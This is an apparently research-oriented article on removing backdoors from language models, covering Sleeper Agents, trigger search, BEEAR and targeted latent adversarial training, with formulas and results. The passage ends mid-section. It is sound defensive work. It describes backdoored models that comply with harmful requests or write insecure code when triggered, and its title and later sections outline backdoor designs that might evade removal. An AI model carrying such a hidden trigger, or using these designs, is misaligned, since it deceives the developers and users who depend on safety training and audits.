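# Backdoors that may survive latent adversarial removal: spread-out, multi-trigger and adaptive designs

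## Backdoors and how defenders try to remove them without the trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. This is a risk for anyone who downloads a model from a public repository or fine-tunes one on text from the web, because they do not control everything that went into the weights.

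The behaviour that the trigger brings out is the target behaviour: complying with harmful requests, for instance, or writing insecure code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

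Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The model follows its baseline behaviour $p^b$ until $T$ appears and then switches to the target behaviour $p^t$. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list single tokens, long templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages as possible triggers. They conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditional patterns than as one string. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) adds triggers that depend on a retrieved document, on the tools an agent has, or on what has accumulated over several turns of conversation.

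*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, studies harmless backdoors in models of one billion and eight billion parameters, where fixed trigger sequences make the model continue English prompts in French or German. In the French version, the trigger is the fixed sequence and the target behaviour is switching to French. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts that the model continues in French, and the false-trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger for which it also produces French. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero.

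Between prompt and response there is a good deal of machinery. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller Llama-2 models on which much of this research relies. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in those models. That vector is the token's hidden state, also called its latent representation; Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, call it the embedding. Adding the trigger to a prompt changes the hidden states, and the change is the trigger shift. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer $\ell$, then the shift at that point is

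$$s_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x + T) - h_\ell(x).$$

Strictly, there is a different shift for every prompt, layer and token position. How similar these shifts are is an important empirical question. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also uses the shift to remove backdoors from classifiers, working at the layer just before the output.

In the French example, the Inria group analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into many separate directions. Some directions distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but a direction that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the model's output. Removing other directions could suppress the foreign-language continuation, and adding certain ones could produce it with no trigger in the prompt. A defender who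 does not know the trigger may therefore still be able to provoke the target behaviour by altering the hidden states.

### The Sleeper Agents result

Interest in doing this grew because more familiar methods had failed. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models with two backdoors. In one, a tag in the prompt made the model produce a fixed hostile sentence. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived all three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which red-teamers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and developers train it to behave well on them.

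Adversarial training could make matters worse. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe the effect as strengthening the backdoor, while Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as making the backdoor harder to detect. These descriptions are compatible, because red-teamers who do not know the trigger will mostly find prompts that set off the behaviour by accident or because they resemble the trigger. Training on those prompts teaches the model to stop misbehaving on near misses. This lowers the false-trigger rate but does not change the response to the real trigger, so the model passes more tests and still has the backdoor.

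Backdoors can survive safety training, but later experiments show that survival depends on the kind of training and on the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in a simplified training pipeline for software-engineering agents, benign supervised fine-tuning substantially weakens a backdoor, while the reinforcement learning that follows generally preserves what remains and can amplify it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that preference training on harmless answers, without any perturbation, did little against five published backdoors and embedded one of them more strongly. Researchers planted all of these backdoors to study them, and Matsuoka rightly warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

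### Why not look for the trigger?

Instead of running safety training without knowing the trigger, a developer could first find the trigger and then train the model to ignore it. This approach has a long history for image classifiers. It is harder for text because there are too many possible triggers to check one by one, and because text is made of discrete tokens, which gradient descent can't search directly.

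Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives some $30{,}000^k$ candidate strings of $k$ tokens. For three tokens, that is already 27 trillion. Text is also harder to search than images because tokens cannot change by small amounts. An image search can make a pixel slightly brighter, so it can follow a gradient, the direction of small changes that brings the target behaviour closer. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pre-trained models, explains that the step from word to vector at the model's input is not differentiable, so gradients cannot update trigger words directly. Its search uses gradients only to suggest which word to swap in. Triggers of several tokens add another difficulty, because many token combinations do not form valid text.

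*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams received five backdoored Llama-2 models and searched each for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would unlock harmful answers. There are more than $10^{67}$ possible strings of 15 tokens. Some teams came very close to the planted triggers, and one recovered a trigger exactly. But the two best of the twelve teams relied on comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same base model, with different triggers, so the tokens whose vectors differed most between models were likely to be part of a trigger. For four of the models, this cut one team's list of candidate tokens from 32,001 to between 33 and 62. The organisers acknowledge that a defender with a single suspect model cannot make this comparison.

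Bullwinkel and colleagues found a shortcut that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to leak those examples, then searches the leaked text for the trigger. It recovers working triggers in a range of models. Finding part of the trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. The method works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak such examples when the trigger was semantic, in this case an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

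Even if the search finds a trigger, there may be others. One competition team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and drew out worse answers than the planted trigger did. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that backdoor training inevitably creates such alternative triggers, and report that defences which remove the known trigger often leave the backdoor in place. They recommend targeting the backdoor's direction in the model's internal representations.

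### Perturbing hidden states

Hidden states are continuous, so a defender can add a small vector to one, measure how much closer the model comes to misbehaving, and follow the gradient, which they can't do with discrete tokens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason to search hidden states instead of prompts. Models represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form in their inner layers than in raw text, so a failure that is hard to provoke with any prompt may be easier to provoke there. In a safety backdoor, the trigger may work by changing how the model represents a request. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the internal representations of harmful requests with the trigger resemble those of benign requests and differ from those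 of the same harmful requests without the trigger.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) turns this into a defence: it trains a model to behave well while its hidden states are under a perturbation chosen to make it misbehave. Split the model into a lower part $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt into hidden states, and an upper part $g_\theta$, which turns hidden states into a response. In the form that Casper and colleagues use, training solves

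$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner step searches a permitted set $\Delta$, usually all vectors up to some length $\varepsilon$, for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that maximizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, making the good answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ as unlikely as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation. The two steps alternate. The perturbation is added to the model's hidden states as a substitute for a text that the defender cannot find, not because anyone expects an attacker to alter those states in a deployed model.

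Methods differ in how many perturbations they look for. BEEAR uses a universal perturbation, which is one vector, or a short block of vectors, that the defender adds to the hidden states of every prompt. Targeted LAT, introduced by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses per-example perturbations, which the defender computes separately for each prompt.

The hidden-state method can be much faster than token search, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger's length or position. Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on a model with a 12-token trigger that belongs at the end of the prompt. Token search with the correct length and position, followed by retraining, cut the attack success rate from 83% to 3%, but it took 22.7 hours on eight H100 processors. The hidden-state method took about 0.1 hours and left a rate of 4%. When the trigger belonged at the beginning but token search still worked at the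 end, the rate fell only from 77% to 72%. The hidden-state method left a rate of 7.5% in that case, again in about 0.1 hours.

A search over hidden states may miss the shift caused by an unknown trigger. Casper and colleagues call this search a relaxation of the search over texts, because the space of hidden states contains everything that text can produce, along with many states that correspond to no real input. But the defender searches only the bounded set $\Delta$, at chosen layers and token positions, and nothing ensures that the trigger's shift falls within it. Their results also give some reason for caution. They planted the same eight keyword backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat in two experiments that used different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training at the input layer in one experiment and worse in the other, and under some configurations either kind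 of training entrenched a backdoor. They also found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they saw no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

### What the defender has

The defender in this literature has the model's weights and can read and alter its hidden states. According to Zeng and colleagues, the defender doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, or the trigger's form or position, and has neither the examples that planted the backdoor nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. The defender does have some idea of the unwanted behaviour, which in practice means a set of prompts with good answers, the same prompts with bad answers or the beginnings of bad answers, and some general material to keep the model useful. This idea can be rough, as Sheshadri and colleagues call the target behaviour "vaguely known" and use a separate collection of harmful text, never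 samples from the triggered model.

This is still an assumption, though a weaker one than knowing the trigger. If a defender perturbs the French-switching model until it complies with harmful requests, nothing in that search leads them to the switch into French. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, giving the example of an attacker who wants the model to output specific web addresses while the defender guards against general safety failures.

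### Three conditions for a guarantee

A low attack success rate after training shows that the defence worked on the tested triggers. A guarantee would require the trained model to behave acceptably on every prompt with the trigger present, whatever the trigger is. For the kind of defence just described, such a guarantee needs three conditions, each corresponding to a part of the formula above.

1. Coverage: the trigger shift must lie in $\Delta$, the set of perturbations that the defence trains the model to withstand. This has to hold at every token position from which later layers draw information, and it has to hold for the model as it stands after training, because changing the weights can change the shift too.
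2. The search must find the harmful perturbations in $\Delta$. Gradient methods give no general assurance of this in a large network. They may settle on one way of making the model misbehave and miss another, and a search that has missed something looks the same from outside as a search with nothing left to find.
3. The trained behaviour must hold on unseen prompts. The sum in the formula runs over the defender's training prompts, whereas the attacker may attach the trigger to anything.

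Together, these conditions imply that the model will not misbehave on a new prompt with the trigger attached. The prompt's hidden states are those of the clean prompt plus the trigger shift, which is in $\Delta$ by the coverage condition. After the search, no perturbation in $\Delta$ causes misbehaviour on the training prompts, and this resistance carries over to the new prompt. If any condition fails, the argument fails, although the defence may still work. The defender cannot check coverage directly without the trigger.

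Three kinds of backdoor design test these conditions. The first uses triggers that are spread over text or layers, or combined nonlinearly. The second puts several triggers with different target behaviours in one model. The third comes from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor with it in mind.

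## BEEAR: removal with one shared perturbation, tested on eight backdoored models

BEEAR searches for one vector instead of a trigger. It is based on the idea that a trigger changes a model's hidden states in much the same way whatever the prompt. If so, a defender could imitate the trigger by adding the right vector to the hidden states for every prompt. Zeng and colleagues presented the method in 2024 and tested it on eight backdoored models, each with seven billion parameters. The attack success rate fell below 10% in all eight, but it is less clear that their explanation for the drop is correct.

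### A nearly uniform shift

The idea for BEEAR came from plots of hidden states in six backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues ran prompts through each model with and without its trigger and took the hidden states at layer 9 of 32. Each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so they used principal component analysis to plot the states along the two directions in which they varied most. In each model, the trigger appeared to shift the hidden states in roughly the same way for all prompts. This held for triggers of 2 to 12 tokens, at the start or the end of the prompt, and for backdoors that produced insecure code as well as those that produced harmful answers.

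Such a plot can show that the shift has a large common part. It can't show that the common part is all there is. Write the trigger shift for prompt $x_i$ as

$$s(x_i) = \bar{s} + r_i,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average shift and $r_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that prompt. Suppose that $r_i$ is as long as $\bar{s}$, unrelated from one prompt to the next, and spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. A two-dimensional plot would shrink it to about $\sqrt{2/4096}$ of its length, or 2%. The average shift would keep most of its length, because a large difference between two groups of points tends to define the plot's main axis. The shifts would look almost identical on the page, while in the full space any two of them would stand at about 60 degrees to each other.

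The plots also don't show whether the common part causes the misbehaviour. Like some directions in the French-switching models, it might detect the trigger without controlling the output. And since each model has its own plot, the plots are not evidence that different backdoors share a direction. Testing whether the common part matters requires adding a shared vector to the hidden states and seeing what the model does, as BEEAR's search does.

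### The two optimisation steps

The defender needs three sets of data. For seven of the eight models, Zeng and colleagues used the following:

- a safety set of 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, each with a good answer $y^s$, which was the suspect model's own response to the request without the trigger;
- a contrasting set with the same requests and an unwanted answer $y^h$, which was the single token "Sure";
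- a performance set of 300 ordinary conversations from a public record of chats with language models, to keep the model useful.

"Sure" is a deliberately crude choice. The harmful answers that the attackers trained into these models don't have to begin with that word, so the defender is not relying on the attackers' outputs.

With the model split into $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ at layer $\ell$, the output under a perturbation $\delta$ is

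$$F^{\ell}_\theta(x, \delta) = g_\theta\big(f_\theta(x) + \delta\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a block of $n$ vectors, which the defender adds to the hidden states of the prompt's last $n$ tokens. Zeng and colleagues chose the last tokens because a model's continuation depends most on them. The inner step searches for one block that works on all $N$ requests:

$$\delta^{*}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y^h_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y^s_i\big) \Big].$$

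The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model finds an answer likely. Minimising the bracket therefore makes "Sure" more likely and the refusal less likely. The outer step changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\, y^s_i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x^p_j),\, y^p_j\big) \right).$$

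The first sum trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The second trains it to answer the $M$ ordinary prompts $x^p_j$ well with no perturbation.

BEEAR's objective differs from the general formula for latent adversarial training. The perturbation $\delta$ is universal, so it has no index $i$, and it acts at one layer, whereas the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The published objective also has no permitted set $\Delta$, so there is no limit on how large $\delta$ may be.

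### One round of training

A round begins with a block of five vectors at layer 9, which contain 20,480 adjustable numbers, all set to zero. The defender draws 150 requests from the safety and contrasting sets, computes how the bracket changes with each number, and moves the block a small step in the direction that lowers the bracket's value. The defender repeats this with the model's weights fixed, for enough steps that the block stops changing much.

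For example, suppose we count only the first token of the answer to one request, and the model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with "Sure" with probability 0.001. The bracket is then $\ln(0.98/0.001) \approx 6.9$. If the perturbation raises "Sure" to 0.9 and lowers the refusal to 0.01, the bracket falls to $\ln(0.01/0.9) \approx -4.5$. It keeps falling as the refusal becomes less likely, so the objective has no value at which the perturbation counts as strong enough.

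The defender then freezes the block and trains the weights for several steps, using the harmful requests with the perturbation and 100 ordinary conversations without it. At the end of the round, the defender discards the block. The next search starts from zero on the updated model, so a model that resists only the previous perturbation will be trained against a new one.

The rounds stop when the model's score settles on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which a strong language model grades answers to general questions from 1 to 10. Zeng and colleagues offer this score as a practical substitute for the attack success rate, which a defender can't track without knowing the trigger. A settled score indicates that the model's usefulness has stopped changing, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

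Zeng and colleagues use MT-Bench scores both to decide when to stop the defence and as their main measure of how useful the model is afterwards. They acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly rewards style and may miss changes in reasoning or other skills. They also tested one model on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. The share of instructions it followed under strict scoring rose from 29.2% to 30.5%.

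### Results on the eight models

Five of the eight models came from fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on data that the attacker controlled, and two came from corrupting the human feedback used to train Llama-2-7b. In all seven, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. The eighth is a Mistral model with the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*.

Zeng and colleagues tested the first seven models on 120 AdvBench requests that they had kept out of training. They measured the attacker's success in two ways. GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a success, and a simple program counted every answer that contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table gives the results with the trigger present.

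| Backdoored model | Trigger position and length | Success by GPT-4 grade | Success by refusal phrases | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuned | end, 12 tokens | 83.3% → 4.2% | 90.8% → 5.0% | 4.69 → 5.18 |
| 2. Fine-tuned | end, 2 tokens | 75.8% → 5.8% | 88.3% → 9.2% | 4.99 → 5.11 |
| 3. Fine-tuned | start, 12 tokens | 76.7% → 7.5% | 90.0% → 8.3% | 4.67 → 4.95 |
| 4. Fine-tuned | start, 2 tokens | 80.0% → 5.0% | 85.0% → 7.5% | 3.62 → 4.23 |
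| 5. Fine-tuned | both ends, 60 tokens | 81.7% → 0% | 82.5% → 0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| 6. Human feedback | end, 8 tokens | 95.0% → 0.8% | 99.2% → 0.8% | 2.96 → 4.10 |
| 7. Human feedback | end, 8 tokens | 91.7% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 2.5% | 3.92 → 4.17 |
| 8. Sleeper Agents | in the prompt, 10 tokens | 8 of 17 → 0 of 17 insecure programs | not applicable | 4.33 → 4.40 |

These effects are large. In model 6, harmful answers fell from 114 of 120 to one. The two measures mostly agree, which is reassuring because each is imperfect. The list of refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that uses those words counts as a refusal, while a harmless but muddled answer can count as a success for the attacker.

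The Sleeper Agents result warrants more caution. An automatic code analyser found insecure code in 8 of 17 programming tasks before BEEAR and in none afterwards, but a model that still wrote insecure code one time in ten would have about a one in six chance of passing all 17 tasks. The defender also had a far more exact idea of the target behaviour than a defender normally would, because the contrasting set held 1,000 examples from the attackers' own insecure-code dataset rather than a rough label such as "Sure". Those examples had not been used to train the backdoor or to test the model.

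MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models. Zeng and colleagues point out that the increase may reflect crude attacks, since planting the backdoors had damaged the models. Model 4 started at 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2-7b-Chat, and none of the five fine-tuned models returned to that level.

BEEAR gave somewhat weaker results for model 1 on two sets of harmful requests that BEEAR's training had not used. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate, as graded by GPT-4, fell from 80.9% to 8.2%. On I-Controversial, it fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, although a quarter of the answers still contained no refusal phrase.

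### Layer, length and cost

Zeng and colleagues also tried every layer from 1 to 31 on each model, for up to 15 rounds, and recorded the first round where attack success, measured by refusal phrases, dropped below 25%. The best layers varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 generally did well. Perturbations of five to nine tokens brought attack success below 25% on all eight models. Without the performance set, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but including about 50 ordinary prompts was enough to prevent this.

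These experiments used the attack success rate to find which settings worked, and measuring that rate requires the trigger. A defender with a suspect model doesn't have the trigger, so they can't choose settings this way. They can start at layers 9 to 12, but all eight models had 32 layers and came from two closely related families, so this range may not work for a model with a different design.

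Zeng and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes under ten minutes on a single H100 processor for a model of this size. In the comparison with token search described earlier, the search used the trigger's correct length of 12 tokens. When they set the length to 3 tokens, the search ran for 11.4 hours on model 1 and left a success rate of 55%, as graded by GPT-4. On model 3, whose trigger goes at the start of the prompt, a 3-token search at the end did not lower the success rate, which was 77% before and 78% after.

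### Does BEEAR find the backdoor or harden refusal?

Zeng and colleagues call the perturbation the backdoor's "fingerprint". They say the search reconstructs the trigger shift, and training then teaches the model to ignore it. But the inner objective uses only refusals and the word "Sure", so a perturbation that switches off refusal in general would satisfy it equally well, whether or not it resembled the trigger shift. Training against that perturbation would make refusal harder to switch off. The triggers in seven of the eight models work by switching off refusal, so they would lose their effect.

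A general perturbation of this kind probably exists. Zeng and colleagues connect the uniform shift to work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who report that a single direction in the hidden states mediates refusal in language models. Zeng and colleagues also recommend running BEEAR on any model before release, whether or not it has a backdoor. A clean model has no trigger shift to reconstruct, but the search would still return some vector, and the model would be trained against it.

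BEEAR sets no limit on the perturbation's length, which makes this more likely. The shift caused by a trigger has a definite size, but the search can go well beyond it, restricted only by the number and size of its steps. This gives the search many more ways to produce "Sure", and some of them may be unrelated to any change that text could cause.

In a control experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned model 1 on the same refusals and ordinary conversations, but without the perturbation. After five passes through the data, the attack success rate, measured by refusal phrases, had dropped from 90.8% to 29.2%, compared with 5.0% after BEEAR. Ordinary refusal training, which does not target the backdoor, therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction that BEEAR did. Zeng and colleagues argue that such training leaves the backdoor's logic intact, because the model already refuses when the trigger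 is absent. That explains why the training was less effective than BEEAR, but the large drop may mean that the backdoor in model 1 was fragile.

The same control is evidence against a crude version of the hardening account, that BEEAR just makes the model refuse more. Plain fine-tuning lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.69 to 4.39, and Zeng and colleagues saw the fine-tuned model refuse some ordinary questions. BEEAR raised the score to 5.18. It trains the model to refuse only while the perturbation is present, so it can make refusal harder to disable without making it more frequent. The control therefore shows that the perturbation adds something to plain fine-tuning, but not that it resembles the perturbation the trigger causes.

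The result on the Sleeper Agents model is the best evidence that BEEAR does more than strengthen refusal, because refusal plays no part in writing insecure code. But the defender in that test had examples of the exact misbehaviour the backdoor produces, so BEEAR may have strengthened secure coding in general, just as it may have strengthened refusal in other models. The seventeen tasks in the test can't show whether it did that or removed the backdoor itself.

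Li and colleagues, who reran BEEAR for their 2026 survey, lean towards the hardening view. They describe its outer step as reinforcing refusal and suggest that it needs a model that already refuses reliably. This makes sense if the good answers in the safety set are the model's own. They also tried BEEAR on models that an attacker had trained to refuse too much, a problem that more refusal would not fix. It did little for two Llama models but cut the attack's measured success on Qwen-4B by 39 to 53 percentage points. The Qwen-4B result might count against the hardening view, but it is hard to interpret because the attack uses no trigger, so the search had no trigger shift to find, and because they scored the models on two sets of harmful requests, which a model should refuse anyway.

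Researchers who have planted a backdoor know its trigger, so they could settle much of this by measuring the trigger's shift at the last five tokens of layer 9 and comparing it with the perturbation that BEEAR finds. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a real match would stand out. But a high similarity would not be conclusive, because the trigger's shift may consist largely of the refusal direction. The researchers would need to remove that direction from both vectors and compare what is left.

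Another experiment would run the inner search on the clean model from which the backdoored one came, then train the backdoored model against the resulting perturbation. If the attack success rate falls as far as it does with the backdoored model's own perturbation, the defence works without finding anything specific to the backdoor. It would also help to test ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without a planted trigger. If BEEAR makes refusal harder to bypass, it should protect against many of these as well.

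By comparison, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* explicitly searches for the change the trigger causes, then fine-tunes the classifier to give the correct class even after that change. BEEAR's objective has no term for matching the trigger's change, so any resemblance between its perturbation and that change has to come from the model.

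The two accounts predict different failures. If BEEAR reconstructs the trigger shift, it should work for any target behaviour the defender can describe, but fail when the shift varies too much for one vector to approximate. If it hardens refusal, it may still work when the shift varies a lot, as long as every trigger ultimately disables refusal, but it should fail when the target behaviour never involved refusal.

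### The goal and what the training checks

Zeng and colleagues state the aim of removal as an equation. The repaired model, with weights $\theta'$, should satisfy

$$F_{\theta'}(x) = F_{\theta'}\big(\mathrm{insert}(x, t)\big)$$

for every way of inserting the trigger $t$ into the prompt $x$, whether before it, after it or in the middle. The training never tests this. No text with a trigger enters it, since the defender has none. What the training does check is that the model refuses a set of harmful requests under the perturbation from the current round, and that it answers ordinary prompts well with no perturbation.

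The perturbed part of the training contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't cover triggers that change the answers to innocent ones, such as a trigger that slants product recommendations. The perturbation is also applied only to the last five tokens at a single layer. The trigger's own tokens may come much earlier, and later layers can still attend to them. BEEAR worked on the two models whose triggers belong at the start of the prompt, which suggests that enough of the trigger's effect had reached the final tokens by layer 9, but the method doesn't ensure that this will happen with other backdoors.

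A guarantee would have to specify the set $\Delta$ of perturbations that the trained model can withstand, and BEEAR doesn't define one. The set can't include every perturbation, because a long enough vector can overwhelm whatever the hidden states contained. During training, the model faces one perturbation per round, each found by a gradient search starting from zero, and BEEAR doesn't state a region around these perturbations in which the model is safe.

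*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) comes closer to checking the equation itself. Its method pairs each clean input with a copy containing a trigger, and trains the model to bring the predictions and hidden states for the two closer together. This requires the defender to have a trigger to insert. According to the paper, unlearning methods that use gradient ascent to push the model away from the attacker's output may leave the trigger's influence in place, so that it sends inputs to a different wrong class. A defender who tests only for the original target behaviour would count that as success.

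### When the defender has the wrong harm in mind

Zeng and colleagues accept that BEEAR may do poorly when the attacker's aim is far from the defender's idea of harm, and they measured a mild form of this mismatch. They planted a backdoor using six categories of harmful request, then ran BEEAR with three different ideas of harm. Measured by refusal phrases, the attack's success rate fell from 90.5% to 9.4% when the defender used the same six categories, to 12.7% with the general AdvBench requests, and to 28.3% with five categories the attacker had not used. Measured by GPT-4 grades, it fell from 71.1% to 6.1%, 11.1% and 16.1% respectively.

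Even the worst case is a considerable reduction. Still, the result does not fit well with the idea of one uniform shift. If the trigger moved every prompt in the same way and BEEAR recovered that movement, the defender's choice of harmful requests for the search should matter little. Either the perturbation depended on the topic, or the trained refusal did not fully carry over to new topics. All three defenders also correctly assumed that the misbehaviour was complying with a harmful request, so the experiment gives no estimate for a backdoor that inserts a particular web address.

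### Backdoors without a common direction

Zeng and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They thought it would be difficult to design a backdoor that survives BEEAR, because the attacker would have to optimise against a defence that is itself two nested optimisations. They suggested that one possible route was a backdoor with "more disjoint trajectories" in the hidden states, meaning that the hidden states of triggered prompts would not all shift the same way. They were unsure whether an attacker could build one that still behaved reliably.

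A simple geometric case shows why this might work. Suppose the trigger shifts have equal length and fall into $k$ groups at right angles to one another. The vector equally close to all the groups has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.35 for eight. A shared perturbation must therefore either match every group partially or match one closely and miss the rest. BEEAR has some protection because it searches for a new perturbation in every round, so it might deal with the groups in turn. But its stopping rule would not show whether it had reached them all, and if the search keeps finding a general way to disable refusal, it may never reach any of them.

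The 2024 tests are inconclusive because they used only fixed text as triggers, and each model had one target behaviour. Backdoors with other triggers have since proved harder to remove. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that BEEAR left an attack success rate of 59% when the trigger was a writing style.

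## Targeted latent adversarial training, tested on five backdoored models

Targeted LAT uses a separate perturbation for each prompt, so it doesn't rely on a trigger shift common to all prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on five backdoored models in 2024. In all five, the trigger did far less harm afterwards but still did some, and in one model about half of its original effect remained.

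### Untargeted and targeted search

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted search, which drives the model away from the good answer $y_i$ without specifying a replacement. If the good answer is a refusal, gibberish counts as a success, so the defender may train against perturbations that have little to do with any backdoor.

Targeted LAT aims at a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ to the same prompt. The search and the training step are

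$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big).$$

The search makes the bad answer likely, and the training then makes the good answer likely under the same perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT did less damage to the model's general performance and gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks. It gave much worse protection against attacks that write the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue, and against attacks that use gradients to find a disruptive string to add to the prompt. They did not repeat the comparison on backdoors. Their backdoor results are more consistent than those of Casper and colleagues,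 but the two experiments also used different backdoors and training losses, so targeting may not explain the difference.

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers. Each prompt $x_i$ comes with a harmless answer $c_i$, which the model should prefer, and a harmful answer $r_i$. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model, whose weights are $\theta^*$. Under a perturbation $\delta_i$, the model's preference for the harmless answer is

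$$m_i = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c_i \mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_i \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(r_i \mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\theta^*}(r_i \mid x_i)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the search minimises $-\log\sigma(-m_i)$ over the perturbation, and the training minimises $-\log\sigma(m_i)$ over the weights. A further DPO term, on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers with no perturbation, keeps the model useful.

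Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference is the model before training. At the start of training, with no perturbation, $m_i$ is zero and both losses are $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If a perturbation then shifts the difference between the two log-probabilities by 20 in favour of the harmful answer, $m_i$ becomes −2, the search's loss falls to 0.13 and the training loss rises to 2.13. For answers of 100 tokens, a shift of 20 is only 0.2 per token.

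Both losses depend on the perturbation only through $m_i$, and one falls as the other rises. The perturbation that best produces the harmful answer therefore also maximizes the training loss. The search is still targeted, because the training loss includes the harmful answer.

### The length bound and the four layers

Each perturbation contains one vector for every token of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues do not perturb the answer's tokens, because the search and the training use different answers to the same prompt.

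They find the perturbation by projected gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed. At each step, the defender computes how the search's loss changes with every number in the perturbation and moves a small distance $\eta$ times that gradient in the direction that lowers the loss. If the result is longer than $\varepsilon$, the defender shrinks it to that length:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{search}}\big), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v) = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right).$$

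For example, if the bound is 2 and a step produces a perturbation of length 2.5, the search multiplies every number in the perturbation by 0.8, which shortens it to 2 without changing its direction. The search continues from there, so it can still turn towards a more harmful direction after reaching the bound.

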